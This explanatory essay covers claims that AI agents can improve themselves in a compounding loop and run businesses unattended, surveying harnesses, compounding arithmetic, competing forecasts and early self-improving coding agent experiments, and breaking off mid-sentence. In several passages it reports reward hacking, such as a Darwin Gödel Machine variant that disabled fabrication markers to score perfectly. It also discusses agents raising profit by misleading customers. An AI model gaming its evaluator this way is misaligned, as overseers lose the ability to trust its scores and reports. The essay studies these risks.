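# Can AI agents improve themselves in a compounding loop and run a business on their own?

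## What the claim says

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, after being trained on a large amount of it. Since about 2025, some founders and engineers have claimed that software built on these models can improve itself repeatedly, with each gain making the next one easier, and that it will eventually run whole companies without people. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* traces the idea of self-improving machines to 1965, when I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines build their own successors and each generation is better at it than the last.

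The claim that AI agents can run a business on their own is recent, but the startup Naïve is already selling a product based on it. Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, lists Naïve as a lab building autonomous companies. Its launch notice, *Naive*, offers software "employees" with their own bank account, email and computing power. They sign up for services and pay for them with "No human in the loop", and their performance is supposed to compound from week to week.

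### Agents and harnesses

The technical name for such an employee is an agent. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defined an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is anything the model can operate through other software, such as a shell (a computer's command line), a browser, an email account, or a bank account.

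A model alone can do none of this. It answers one prompt and stops, and it has no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. The harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model that turn it into an agent. It gathers the text the model needs for its next step, sends it off and reads the reply. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, say to refund an order, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text for the next call. This goes on until the agent reaches the goal or a stopping rule ends the run. (Engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also speak of an "evaluation harness", which is a different thing: the machinery that runs tests on an agent and grades it.)

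*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a harness as tools, context (the text assembled for one call), memory (information stored for later calls), skills (reusable instructions, sometimes with scripts) and the code that coordinates the rest. Nearly all of that is text or code, which an agent can edit if it has access to the files. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, therefore treats changes to the harness as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

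### One turn of the loop

A shop's agent might answer customers' emails and keep promising refunds after the 30-day deadline. In a self-improvement loop, the agent first reads the records of its failures and drafts a note, such as "check the order date before you mention a refund". It saves the note where the harness will load it. The changed agent then answers, say, fifty old emails for which the shop knows the right answer, and the loop compares its score with the unchanged agent's. If the score went up, the loop keeps the note; otherwise it deletes it. Finally, the agent records what it tried and the result, so that a later round does not repeat a failed idea.

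Programmers already run something close to this. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent picks a task from a list, writes the code, and runs the tests. If the tests pass, it saves the code to the project's permanent history. It then logs any lesson and starts the next task with an empty context. The lessons go into a file, usually called AGENTS.md, which the harness loads again for later tasks. A typical entry warns against using an outdated part of the product's interface. The tests check only the code, so a wrong lesson can stay in the file and mislead the agent on every later task.

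Zhou and colleagues write the general case as a step from *A*ₜ to *A*ₜ₊₁, where *A*ₜ is the whole agent in round *t*, including both model and harness. Each round consists of constructing a candidate, getting feedback on it and deciding what to retain. The process is recursive because the new agent *A*ₜ₊₁ both does the next tasks and constructs the next candidate. An agent that only reruns a failing test until it passes has improved one output, but it starts the next task unchanged. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) also distinguishes a revision within one episode from a change that persists, and it treats changes to the procedure that generates, evaluates or admits future updates as a further category.

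The evaluator is whatever does the scoring. It can be a test suite, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), another model, a person or the market. Chen and colleagues include an evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because "better" has no meaning without one. The agent must also not be able to change the evaluator, since it could then raise its score without getting any better at the work.

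Even an honest evaluator makes mistakes. If the email agent rises from 38 right answers out of fifty to 40, the two extra may be luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) tested this problem with the models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash on three benchmarks of reading and programming. When the rule was simply to keep whatever scored higher, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates were in fact inferior. A statistical test that adjusts how much evidence it requires reduced this to 2.78%. However, an overcautious rule also rejects good changes. The problem is harder for a business than for a coding benchmark, because a test suite returns results in seconds, while sales take weeks to come in and also depend on the season and on competitors.

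### Notes, code and weights

The easiest things for a loop to change are the agent's notes and skill files, which are plain text that a person can read and quickly revert. In one example from *implicit feedback loops*, an assistant program failed to look up a board game, and its owner set up a loop that now runs every night and collects all tasks marked "failed".

The agent makes a deeper change when it rewrites its harness code, the program that runs it. This code determines how often the agent retries a failed command, how it shortens a long conversation, and which tools it has.

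The model's weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. Changing them requires more training. In SEAL, a research system that Zhou and colleagues describe, the model writes its own training material. The system then trains the model on that material and uses the model's later scores as the reward for writing better material. Other loops change the training program. In the researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, an agent edits the code that trains a small model and keeps the edits that lower the model's error.

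A company that pays a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic for each model call can change the notes, the skills and, if it builds its own harness, the harness code. It can't change the weights directly, because they are on the provider's machines. Some providers sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's examples, but the provider decides which models can be fine-tuned and on what terms. A company that wants to control the weights itself has to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and pay for the training.

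Most claims about self-improving businesses therefore concern agents whose weights stay fixed while the harness around them changes. Measurements of their improvement can mislead because providers replace their models with better ones every few months. When an agent improves on the day of a new release, the gain comes from the provider's new model rather than the agent's own loop.

### Compounding

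A loop compounds when each round's gain raises the gain available in later rounds, a term borrowed from interest on savings. Suppose three loops start at a level of 100 and run for 20 rounds. The first gains a fixed 5 points per round. The second gains 5% of its current level each round, so its level after *n* rounds is 100 × 1.05ⁿ. The third also starts with a 5% gain, but the percentage halves every round: 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on.

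| After round | Fixed gain of 5 points | Gain of 5% of current level | Gain of 5%, halving each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | 110 | 110.3 | 107.6 |
| 3 | 115 | 115.8 | 109.0 |
| 5 | 125 | 127.6 | 110.0 |
| 10 | 150 | 162.9 | 110.3 |
| 20 | 200 | 265.3 | 110.3 |

The three loops are identical after one round and within three points of each other after two, so an evaluator with an error of a few points could not tell them apart. The halving loop can be distinguished by about the fifth round, but the fixed and compounding loops are still less than three points apart then, and only a longer run separates them. A demonstration of two or three rounds of progress is compatible with all three loops.

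*Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing on improving the harness around the model Kimi K3, which raised its score from 69 to 79 out of 89 tasks. This result does not show whether the agent got better at finding the next change, which compounding requires. Only ten tasks remain unsolved, so a second gain of the same size would reach the test's maximum score.

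*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that an agent that starts at *V* on a scale ending at 1 and never falls back can gain at most 1 − *V* in total, so its gains must shrink towards zero. The same is true of any score with a ceiling. Unlimited growth requires gains that stay above some fixed minimum. The loop with a steady 5 points meets that condition without compounding, so "it never levels off" and "it compounds" are separate findings. An agent with fixed weights may or may not level off, because the harness can keep expanding what the agent can do. In the worked example, an agent writes a script for running tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds to check repairs it couldn't check before.

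The AGENTS.md file is a less obvious case. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* presents it as a way for each improvement to make future ones easier, and for a while it may well be. But a note that stops the agent from repeating a mistake saves only the work that mistake used to cause. Once the file covers the common mistakes, the remaining ones are rarer and each new note helps less, as in the halving loop. A note counts towards compounding only if it helps the agent find further improvements.

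*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models two opposing effects in AI research as a whole, including the work of human researchers. The first is the recursive gain, which is how much a more capable AI speeds up the research that improves it. The second is "frontier hardening", which means that the next improvement takes more effort as capability advances. *Hyperagents* (2026) gives a small example, noting that raising a score from 0.7 to 0.8 is typically harder than raising it from 0.0 to 0.1. The model also includes the delay before a gain leads to better research, which may matter most for a company. Twenty rounds of 5% improvement take under three weeks if each round lasts a night, but five years if each has to wait for quarterly accounts.

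### From the Ralph loop to the self-improving company

The current enthusiasm grew out of the simple method of feeding a model the same prompt again and again. Sources differ on when Geoffrey Huntley, an independent software engineer, discovered it. Zigler's *Mastering Ralph loops transforms software engineering with LLM automation* gives February 2024, while Conffab's *Origin Story* (2026) begins the story in roughly May 2025. The dates of later events are firmer. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, describes seeing Huntley demonstrate the method to about 15 people in June 2025. That July, Huntley published it as a one-line script that repeatedly gives a coding agent the same file of instructions, and named it after Ralph Wiggum, the hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. Anthropic released its own plugin in December, and by the end of the year the Ralph loop had gone viral. The basic loop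 improves a product but doesn't change the agent. In January 2026, however, Huntley (2026) announced a larger aim in *everything is a ralph loop*, which was to have loops that "evolve products and optimise automatically for revenue generation". In May, Y Combinator released a video on creating a self-improving company, which Glasp's *How to Create a Self-Improving AI Company* (2026) dates to the 21st. By August, Bailey (2026) was telling chief executives in *How to Build a Self-Improving Business* that stringing enough loops together begins to create such a business.

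The people building these firms often claim less than the label implies. In *the self improving company*, mikerubini concedes that most of these firms, including the author's own, are a few real loops surrounded by ordinary work.

### Running a business, with help and without

Running a business means doing a list of jobs:

- choosing a product that somebody wants
- building it, or buying it in
- finding customers
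- setting prices
- paying suppliers, taxes and other bills
- serving the customers after the sale
- obeying the law

Bailey's two main examples, a loop that tests changes to a landing page every night and a loop that improves an agent's replies to customers, cover parts of two of these. Both loops have a metric to improve. Choosing a product has no such metric until the product is on the market, and feedback on legal compliance comes mostly as penalties.

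An agent can do each of these jobs with help or unattended. Unattended means that no person corrects anything between the start and the final result. Somebody may still set the goal, put money in the account and switch the agent on. The agent is not unattended if a founder approves the week's advertising budget, gets it past a login it cannot manage or restarts it after a crash. Running ten agents and presenting the one that made money doesn't count either, because a person evaluated the results and chose among them.

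Chen and colleagues name the steps in between. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, scoring is automatic, but people audit the outcomes and decide which changes to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the work they surveyed has a human on the loop.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades autonomy on a similar scale. At its middle level, an agent does most tasks alone but needs a person for the critical decisions, and at the top level it does everything without oversight. The paper reports that no top-level agents are in operation yet, but it cites a 2025 publication for this, and the field can change a lot in a year.

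The strictest version of the business claim appears in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which considers AI systems that earn enough to sustain and extend their own operation with no human involvement. Others use similar words for much weaker claims. *The autonomous company* quotes an essay from the software firm Replit in which "People still choose the destination" while agents take over more and more of the steps. Bailey also thinks that, for now, people have to make sure the agents pursue the right goals. Accountability is another obstacle, which better software may not remove. Willison objects to using agents as substitutes for staff because agents, unlike people, cannot take responsibility for decisions. Several of the jobs on the list, especially taxes and legal duties, need someone accountable for them.

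### Four links

Taken at full strength, the claim is a chain:

1. The agent improves. Its changes make it better at its work, and the higher score is neither luck nor a trick.
2. The improvement compounds. Each gain enlarges the later ones, for long enough to matter.
3. It carries over to business results. A better agent means more profit, as well as more code or a higher benchmark score.
4. No person is needed, for the work itself or for the corrections along the way.

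All four parts of the claim must hold. An agent could improve for a month and then level off, which would leave its owner with a good tool but no runaway improvement. It could get better at writing software at a compounding rate, yet produce nothing that anyone buys. It could also run a small shop unattended for years without improving, which would be remarkable but would not satisfy the claim. Someone who gives each part a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 24% chance.

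Evidence for one link is also of little use in judging the next. A rising benchmark score can help show whether the agent is improving, but not whether customers will pay for the result or who stepped in when the agent got stuck.

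## Three positions and the argument for each

People who have seen the same demonstrations disagree about how much of this chain will work. Some founders and researchers expect agents to run whole companies within a few years. Others think self-improvement loops work, but only while people choose the goals and judge the results. Sceptics expect agents to go off course once nobody corrects them. These categories are simplified, since the best-known optimists each defend only part of the claim. Several participants also sell something whose value depends on the answer.

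### The case that self-running companies are in reach

An agent is software, and even training a new model consists largely of writing and running programs. So a model that gets better at programming also gets better at changing the software and training that determine how well it programs. Most tools lack this property; making a delivery van faster, for example, doesn't make it any better at building vans.

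In May 2026, Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* applied this reasoning to building AI models. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he says he relied mainly on public information. He argues that AI research advances mostly through routine work, in which researchers take a system that performs well, make it bigger, fix what breaks and repeat. Many of the tasks involved, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, would take a person a few hours, and agents can now do tasks of that length. Clark does not think models can invent radical new ideas yet, but he bets that they can advance the field without such ideas, though more slowly.

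He thinks there is about a 60% chance that a leading model will train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He puts the chance at 30% for 2027 and does not expect it to happen in 2026. He says that if it has not happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

Clark is much more cautious about companies. He expects a new generation of firms that spend heavily on computing and employ few people, and he thinks these firms will increasingly trade with each other. He says AI systems may "eventually" be able to run corporations entirely on their own, but he gives no date or probability. He also expects bottlenecks wherever fast digital work meets the slow physical world, as in drug trials. His essay is therefore evidence of what a well-informed person believes about self-improvement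 in AI laboratories, but it gives little support to a forecast about AI-run shops.

The argument extends from laboratories to ordinary firms only if most of what a firm does can be put into text and software. Tom Blomfield defended this premise in the Y Combinator talk of May 2026. According to the transcript, *From Roman Legions to AI Loops*, he said that the knowledge of how a company works sits in people's heads, chat messages, emails and documents. He argued that once a company makes this knowledge readable by software, it can replace its hierarchy with "a set of recursive self-improving AI loops" and get better while its staff sleep.

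Peregian Digital Hub's *Rebuilding companies around self-improving AI loops* (2026) lists the five layers of such a loop as sensors, policy, tools, a quality gate and learning. For the shop whose agent promised late refunds, the sensors would collect complaints, the policy would contain the refund rules, and the tools would let the agent answer emails and issue refunds. The quality gate would test proposed changes before they reached customers, and the learning layer would store what worked. Blomfield's own example was a monitoring agent inside Y Combinator that watches the queries staff send to other agents, diagnoses the failures and proposes fixes. Y Combinator invests in companies that sell this kind of system, including Naïve.

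Blomfield's premise is plausible for rules and procedures. It is weaker for things nobody at the company knows, such as whether anyone will want next year's product, because writing down everything the staff know would not answer that question.

Another argument is the trend in task length. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes on half its attempts. Clark puts this at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. He adds that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thinks 100 hours is a reasonable expectation for the end of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay that Clark co-wrote, puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year,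 which is a little over seven doublings from 12 hours. At that pace, a model would have even odds of completing a year-long task by the middle of 2028.

Twelve hours is how long a person would need, and the agent may take far more or far less time. The tasks are mostly software tasks with a clear end, unlike running a business, which has no end point at which someone grades the work.

Unlike staff, agents can also work around the clock and share a lesson instantly. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding-tool company Cursor, had announced a web browser written by a swarm of agents. He said they worked for a week without human intervention and that the result "kind of works". An experienced employee may need months to train a successor, while one agent's new skill file can reach a thousand others in the time it takes to copy it, though bad lessons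 spread just as fast.

Andon Labs goes furthest on the business side. Its business is testing agents, and AI Engineer's *Andon Labs* names AI laboratories as its main customers. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* describes its aim as autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop". The company expects models to need no supporting software by 2027 except the safety protocols that align and control them. In another version of its Y Combinator listing, it calls the safety that human reviewers provide "a mirage" and proposes research on controlling agents instead.

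Its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, estimated at a Fortune conference in June 2026 when businesses could run without human decision-makers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Petersson thinks a vending machine business could do so now, a company like the retailer Walmart in perhaps two years, and health care in perhaps five. He attributes the differences to regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world. He advises large firms to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the company alongside the real one and see where it fails.

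"No human decision-makers" is a narrower condition than "no humans". Petersson's agents still employ people for physical work. He admits that the agents do best in simple operations and get overwhelmed when a hundred requests arrive at once. He is also assessing his own company's project when he says that people could hardly run the vending machine better.

Petersson's timetable does not depend on self-improvement, because his agents could take over a shop simply because Anthropic or OpenAI released a better model. Clark argues for self-improvement but says little about when a company could run itself. Those who combine the two claims are mainly people selling or funding the new firms, such as Naïve and its investor Y Combinator.

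Anthropic gave a more modest reason for testing agents on a small office shop. Models are worth more if they can work for days or weeks without help, and such a shop is about the simplest business there is. If an agent could not run it, "vibe management" would not soon follow "vibe coding", the practice of letting a model write software with little supervision. Failure is more informative than success here, because an agent that can't run a vending machine probably can't run Walmart, while success with the machine wouldn't show that an agent was close to running a company that size.

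### The case for loops inside limits that people set

Philipp Schmid, an engineer, argues in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that agents can already improve themselves because each agent is scored by "a ruler it doesn't control". He thinks even a model with fixed weights can improve a lot this way, and that self-improvement loops already produce faster training code and better tools.

Schmid calls a system "recursive" only if it also gets better at judging, so that later rounds face a harder test that the agent still cannot cheat. He knows of no public system that does this. He regards reward hacking (raising the score without doing better work) as the default behaviour of any system asked to raise a number, so for now somebody else has to control the test. That person also has to decide what counts as a win, and Schmid doubts that this kind of taste can be turned into a metric. He cites a Princeton-led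 study in which agents could do much of the engineering of AI research but struggled to choose original and useful directions.

An optimist could answer that business already has a suitable measure of improvement in profit. Profit has no upper limit, and an honest agent can't edit it, because the money comes from customers. But profit doesn't show which ways of earning it the owner would accept. An agent can raise this quarter's profit by misleading customers, skipping maintenance or ignoring a tax bill, and the cost may come a year later. Somebody has to decide that these don't count as improvements, and Schmid leaves that decision to people.

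*When AI builds itself* reaches a similar position from a company with every reason to be enthusiastic, since Anthropic sells the models. It sets out three possible futures for AI development:

- The trend stalls. Scaling up models might never produce the judgement of a great researcher, or chips and electricity might run short. Today's models would still spread through the economy, and a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000. Anthropic includes this for completeness and thinks it unlikely.
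- AI development becomes substantially automated, but people continue to set research directions and judge results. A company of 100 could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.
- AI systems become capable of full recursive self-improvement and build their own successors. The supply of computing power then determines the pace, and people mostly oversee and verify.

Anthropic thinks the middle future, in which people keep setting directions, is the most likely given its evidence. It says that inside the company, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in choosing goals. People are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

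This view does not rule out compounding. Anthropic expects it even if Claude never acquires good research taste, because each person would direct far more work than before. What limits the gain is the part that people still do, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows by how much. If people do a share *h* of the work at the old speed and agents do the rest *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

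1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*).

If people do 10% of the work and agents do the rest a hundred times faster, the whole job gets done about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would only make it ten times faster. At Anthropic, for example, engineers now produce so much code with Claude that human review has already become a bottleneck.

The formula also makes Anthropic's numbers look ambitious. For 100 people to do the work of 10,000, the human part can be at most 1% of the original work, and for 100,000, at most 0.1%. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. At 5%, the speedup is at most a factor of 20. The larger multiples therefore require agents to speed up the directing and judging too, and at some point it becomes hard to say that people are still doing that work.

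Salesforce makes the commercial version of the argument. It sells Agentforce, a product companies use to deploy agents, so it has an interest in persuading them that a better model alone won't be enough. Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* describes two hypothetical teams that launch the same agent on the same day. Only one team adds a self-improvement loop, and after three months its agent is far better and cheaper to run. Salesforce concludes, "A model is something you rent. A loop belongs to you." It reports no experiment that tests this comparison.

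The mechanism Salesforce describes is sensible enough. Every confirmed fix becomes a permanent test, so the same fault can't return unnoticed, and every new skill goes into a shared library. Salesforce concludes that each turn of the loop makes the next one faster, which would be compounding in the strict sense. But it gives no measurements for this, and a permanent test, like a note in AGENTS.md, mainly protects earlier gains.

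Salesforce lets the owners of the business define "better" by choosing the measures of success and the limits on what the agent may do. They can also require a person's approval at any stage. The company thinks individual approvals work with one or two agents, but that with ten to a hundred, the loop has to run under rules instead. So even a company that sells supervised loops expects supervision to decrease as the number of agents grows.

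This camp is least sure how long people will stay necessary. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. If so, the bounded view is correct for 2026 but could be wrong by 2028. Others expect people to stay necessary for longer. The article *RSI Is the New AGI* calls recursive self-improvement a distant prospect that probably needs several breakthroughs. It quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, on bottlenecks in data and computing power, and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found "some marketing" in Anthropic's essay alongside a lot of sincere belief.

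### The case that agents stall without outside correction

The sceptics' simplest argument is arithmetic. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and the job needs 100 steps in a row to go right. Its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Longer jobs are worse:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
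| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that runs a shop for a year takes many thousands of steps, so by this reasoning even an excellent one is bound to fail. Clark, though optimistic, applies the same calculation to safety. If a method for keeping models well-behaved is 99.9% accurate and each generation of models trains the next, the accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and a little over 60% after 500.

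The usual reply is that agents can repair their mistakes. A coding agent runs the tests, sees that one fails and tries again. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but repairs 90% of those errors, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and its chance of finishing 100 steps with no unrepaired error rises from 37% to 90%. For *n* steps, the chance is (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ, where *e* is the error rate and *c* is the share of errors that the agent repairs. An agent with a 1% error rate would have to repair about 99% of its errors to have a 90% chance over 1,000 steps.

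Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at this. Anthropic says its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the most open-ended tasks. But another Claude model classifies which sessions were successful, so the figures depend partly on a model related to the one being tested.

The arithmetic overstates the risk to a shop by assuming that any unrepaired mistake ruins everything. Most business mistakes cost little. If an agent orders too many crisps, the shop sells them at a discount. But the arithmetic also understates the risk by treating errors as independent. A false note in the agent's memory can cause the same mistake every day, and a model that misunderstood a contract the first time is likely to misunderstand it again when it checks its work. Some steps are also hard to undo. A programmer can restore yesterday's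 version of the code, but it is harder to recover a payment to a fraudster or take back a false tax return.

The trend in task length looks less dramatic once reliability is considered, because METR's 12-hour figure is for a 50% chance of success. If failures occur at a constant rate, the same model reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. The trend still favours the optimists, because Anthropic notes that it looks the same at 80% reliability. If it also holds at 99%, the length of task a model can complete with that reliability also doubles every four months, about two years behind the 50% figure.

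The next argument is that an agent can learn to exploit flaws in how it is evaluated. Salesforce itself warns that an agent scored on closed customer cases may learn to give shorter and less helpful answers, because these close cases faster. It also cites an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that rewrites its own code. One variant, instructed to raise its score for not making things up, stopped logging the markers that the test used to detect fabrication and got a perfect score. A good test suite limits such tricks in programming, but much of a business has no equivalent, so the loop has to rely on a substitute, such as customer ratings or another model's assessment. Any flaw in that substitute matters more as the agent gets better at raising its score.

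Real sales are harder to fake, but improvements in them take a long time to detect. Suppose 2% of visitors to an online shop buy something, and a new page design would raise this to 2.2%, a tenth more orders. By the usual statistical standards, the shop needs about 80,000 visitors for each version to detect the difference. At 500 visitors a day this takes more than ten months, during which a coding loop with one round per night would complete over 300 rounds. The shop could get an answer sooner by measuring clicks or the behavior of simulated customers, but it would have to know that these go together with sales. An agent rewarded for clicks will increase clicks, whether or not sales also rise.

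In *A Bear Case*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2025, Ruthenis (2025) combined several of these doubts into a forecast. Ruthenis predicted that training by trial and error would work where answers are easy to check but would not start a self-improvement loop in "soft" domains. Models would become reliable tools in fixed settings and fail outside them. Agents would keep losing track of what they were doing on long tasks, as they did at the time in large collections of code. Into the 2030s, language models would be very useful tools that people direct, but none would be broadly capable agents. On this account, a business is close to the worst case for an AI agent, because much of the work is hard to score and the setting keeps changing.

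Ruthenis also argued that if models had any real capacity for autonomy, AutoGPT, a simple 2023 program that let a model prompt itself towards a goal, would have brought it out. Ruthenis took the elaborate harnesses that agents later needed as a sign that the capacity was missing. This argument now looks weaker. The Ralph loop is hardly more sophisticated than AutoGPT, yet programmers adopted it within a year of the forecast, presumably because newer models could do useful work in it.

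Ruthenis's forecast for software has held up poorly overall. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, the upper end of what its tasks could measure. Ruthenis had already discounted such measurements because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so the daily use of agents inside AI companies is stronger evidence against the forecast. Ruthenis also expected the rival views to lose their plausibility by the end of 2025, but Clark and Anthropic published theirs in 2026.

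Other parts of *A Bear Case* still hold. Anthropic's people still choose the problems and judge the results, which fits the description of a powerful tool better than that of an independent agent. Whether self-improvement works in soft domains remains open. *A Bear Case* also said that its remaining predictions might no longer hold if models solved mathematics, which Ruthenis did not expect. When Clark wrote in May 2026, he could point to mathematicians who had worked through about 700 open problems with a Gemini model and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. Models have gone well beyond that since, so the condition may be met sooner than Ruthenis thought.

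Some sceptics think the problem lies in the organisation. SoftwareSeni, a software company, argues that agents can't schedule their own work and need prompts from outside, so the founder of a one-person company ends up directing every agent's attention. A timer can start the agents, as it does in the nightly loops programmers run today, but it can't decide what is worth doing. SoftwareSeni also cites a declaration that Kent Beck, Laura Tacho and Steve Yegge, three well-known figures in software engineering, wrote at a workshop in February 2026. They hold that the constraints on organisations are human and systemic, and they doubt that any technology improves performance until someone deals with those constraints. If they are right, a company whose agents never stall could still perform no better.

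### Where the views part

All three camps accept that an agent can get better at a task with a clear score. They disagree about how quickly the returns shrink after that. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest unknowns in its forecast, because nobody knows the shape of the function that relates talent and computing power to progress. The question is easier to study for a single company, because a researcher can leave the model unchanged, run the loop for hundreds of rounds, score it on tasks the agent has never seen and check whether improvements are still as easy to find in the later rounds as in the early ones.

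Another open question is whether agents can catch their own mistakes where no test exists. The reply to the reliability arithmetic, that agents can correct their mistakes, works well in programming because an agent can learn from a failed test that something is wrong. It is less clear how an agent would notice that it had misjudged a supplier or set its prices too low. If agents repair such errors about as often as they repair faulty code, the sceptics lose their best argument.

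Recording how often people step in, and why, would help to separate the views. If a shop needs a person twice a month, each time to decide whether to enter a new market or drop a product, that fits the view that people are needed for goals and judgement. If the person keeps coming in to cancel duplicate orders and correct invented invoices, the sceptics are right. For the optimists to be right, both kinds of intervention have to stop, without the work being quietly moved to a contractor or the agent's supplier.

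The right comparison for a self-running company is a firm that uses the same AI agents but keeps its managers, since any competitor can buy those agents. Beating a firm that uses no AI would prove little. The optimists have to show that removing the managers saves more money than their judgement is worth.

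## Do self-improving agents keep improving?

Several research teams have run self-improvement loops long enough to plot the agents' progress. Most of them used coding agents. Gains should be most likely to compound in these agents, because the skill they use on their tasks is also the skill they need to rewrite their own harness.

### The first curves

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent edit all of its own Python code while the models inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, stayed the same. Each round began with a test of the newest version. The best version so far then read the results of all earlier versions, chose one improvement and wrote the code for it, which produced the next version.

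The score that decided which version was best rewarded speed and low cost as well as correct answers:

*U* = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Costs above $10 per task counted as $10. The loop stopped any attempt that reached 300 seconds and halved its score. A version could therefore win by solving the same tasks faster.

One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real faults in open-source Python projects. On a random subset of 50 tasks, the agent's success rate went from 17% to a peak of 53% in a run of 15 rounds that cost about $7,000. The rise was uneven:

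| Rounds | Success rate in each round | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 17%, 14%, 17%, 22% | 17.5% | |
| 4–7 | 38%, 30%, 37%, 33% | 34.5% | +17.0 points |
| 8–11 | 27%, 47%, 46%, 44% | 41.0% | +6.5 points |
| 12–15 | 44%, 27%, 53%, 51% | 43.8% | +2.8 points |

The gains shrink, roughly as in the halving loop of the worked example. Two bad versions, in rounds 8 and 13, lower the later averages, but without them the gains still fall from 17 points to 11 and then to 4. With only 50 tasks, chance can change a single score by several points, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Still, nothing suggests that the gains are growing.

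Some of the early gain could also happen only once. The first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, which is slow under a five-minute time limit. Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the initial improvement came from faster editing and lower cost, and that the time limit probably made the starting score understate the model's ability.

Scores on the other benchmarks rose less. The score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, rose from 65% to 71%, with dips as low as 54%. In a separate run on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the loop found almost no improvements. The o3-mini model alone scored 87% and 79% on these two tests, while the whole agent started at an average of 76%. The main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids the loop added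 interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

The agent also had trouble thinking of good changes. Early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to produce variations on it. Each bad idea led to a long editing session and an expensive round of tests.

### An archive of ancestors

The Darwin Gödel Machine deals with this last problem by keeping old versions available. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 as a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about a real agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a benchmark and adds a version of natural selection. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces a line of systems back to Schmidhuber's idea.

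The run starts with one simple agent that has two tools, a command line and a file editor. Each iteration then works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Versions with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every version has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
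4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it enters the archive and takes 50 more. The best versions take 200 in total.

After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best version solved 50% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it attempted, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a second run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had learned to view files by line and replace single passages. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

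Zhang and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed. In one comparison, the original agent wrote all the changes instead of letting improved versions write them. Gains came early and then tapered off quickly, which is the best evidence in the 2025 work that having improved agents make further changes helps. In the other comparison, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest version, so a single bad change made every later improvement harder. The full system could return to earlier versions. Its best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than the versions they were built from.

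The improvements also carried over to other models and, less evenly, to other benchmarks:

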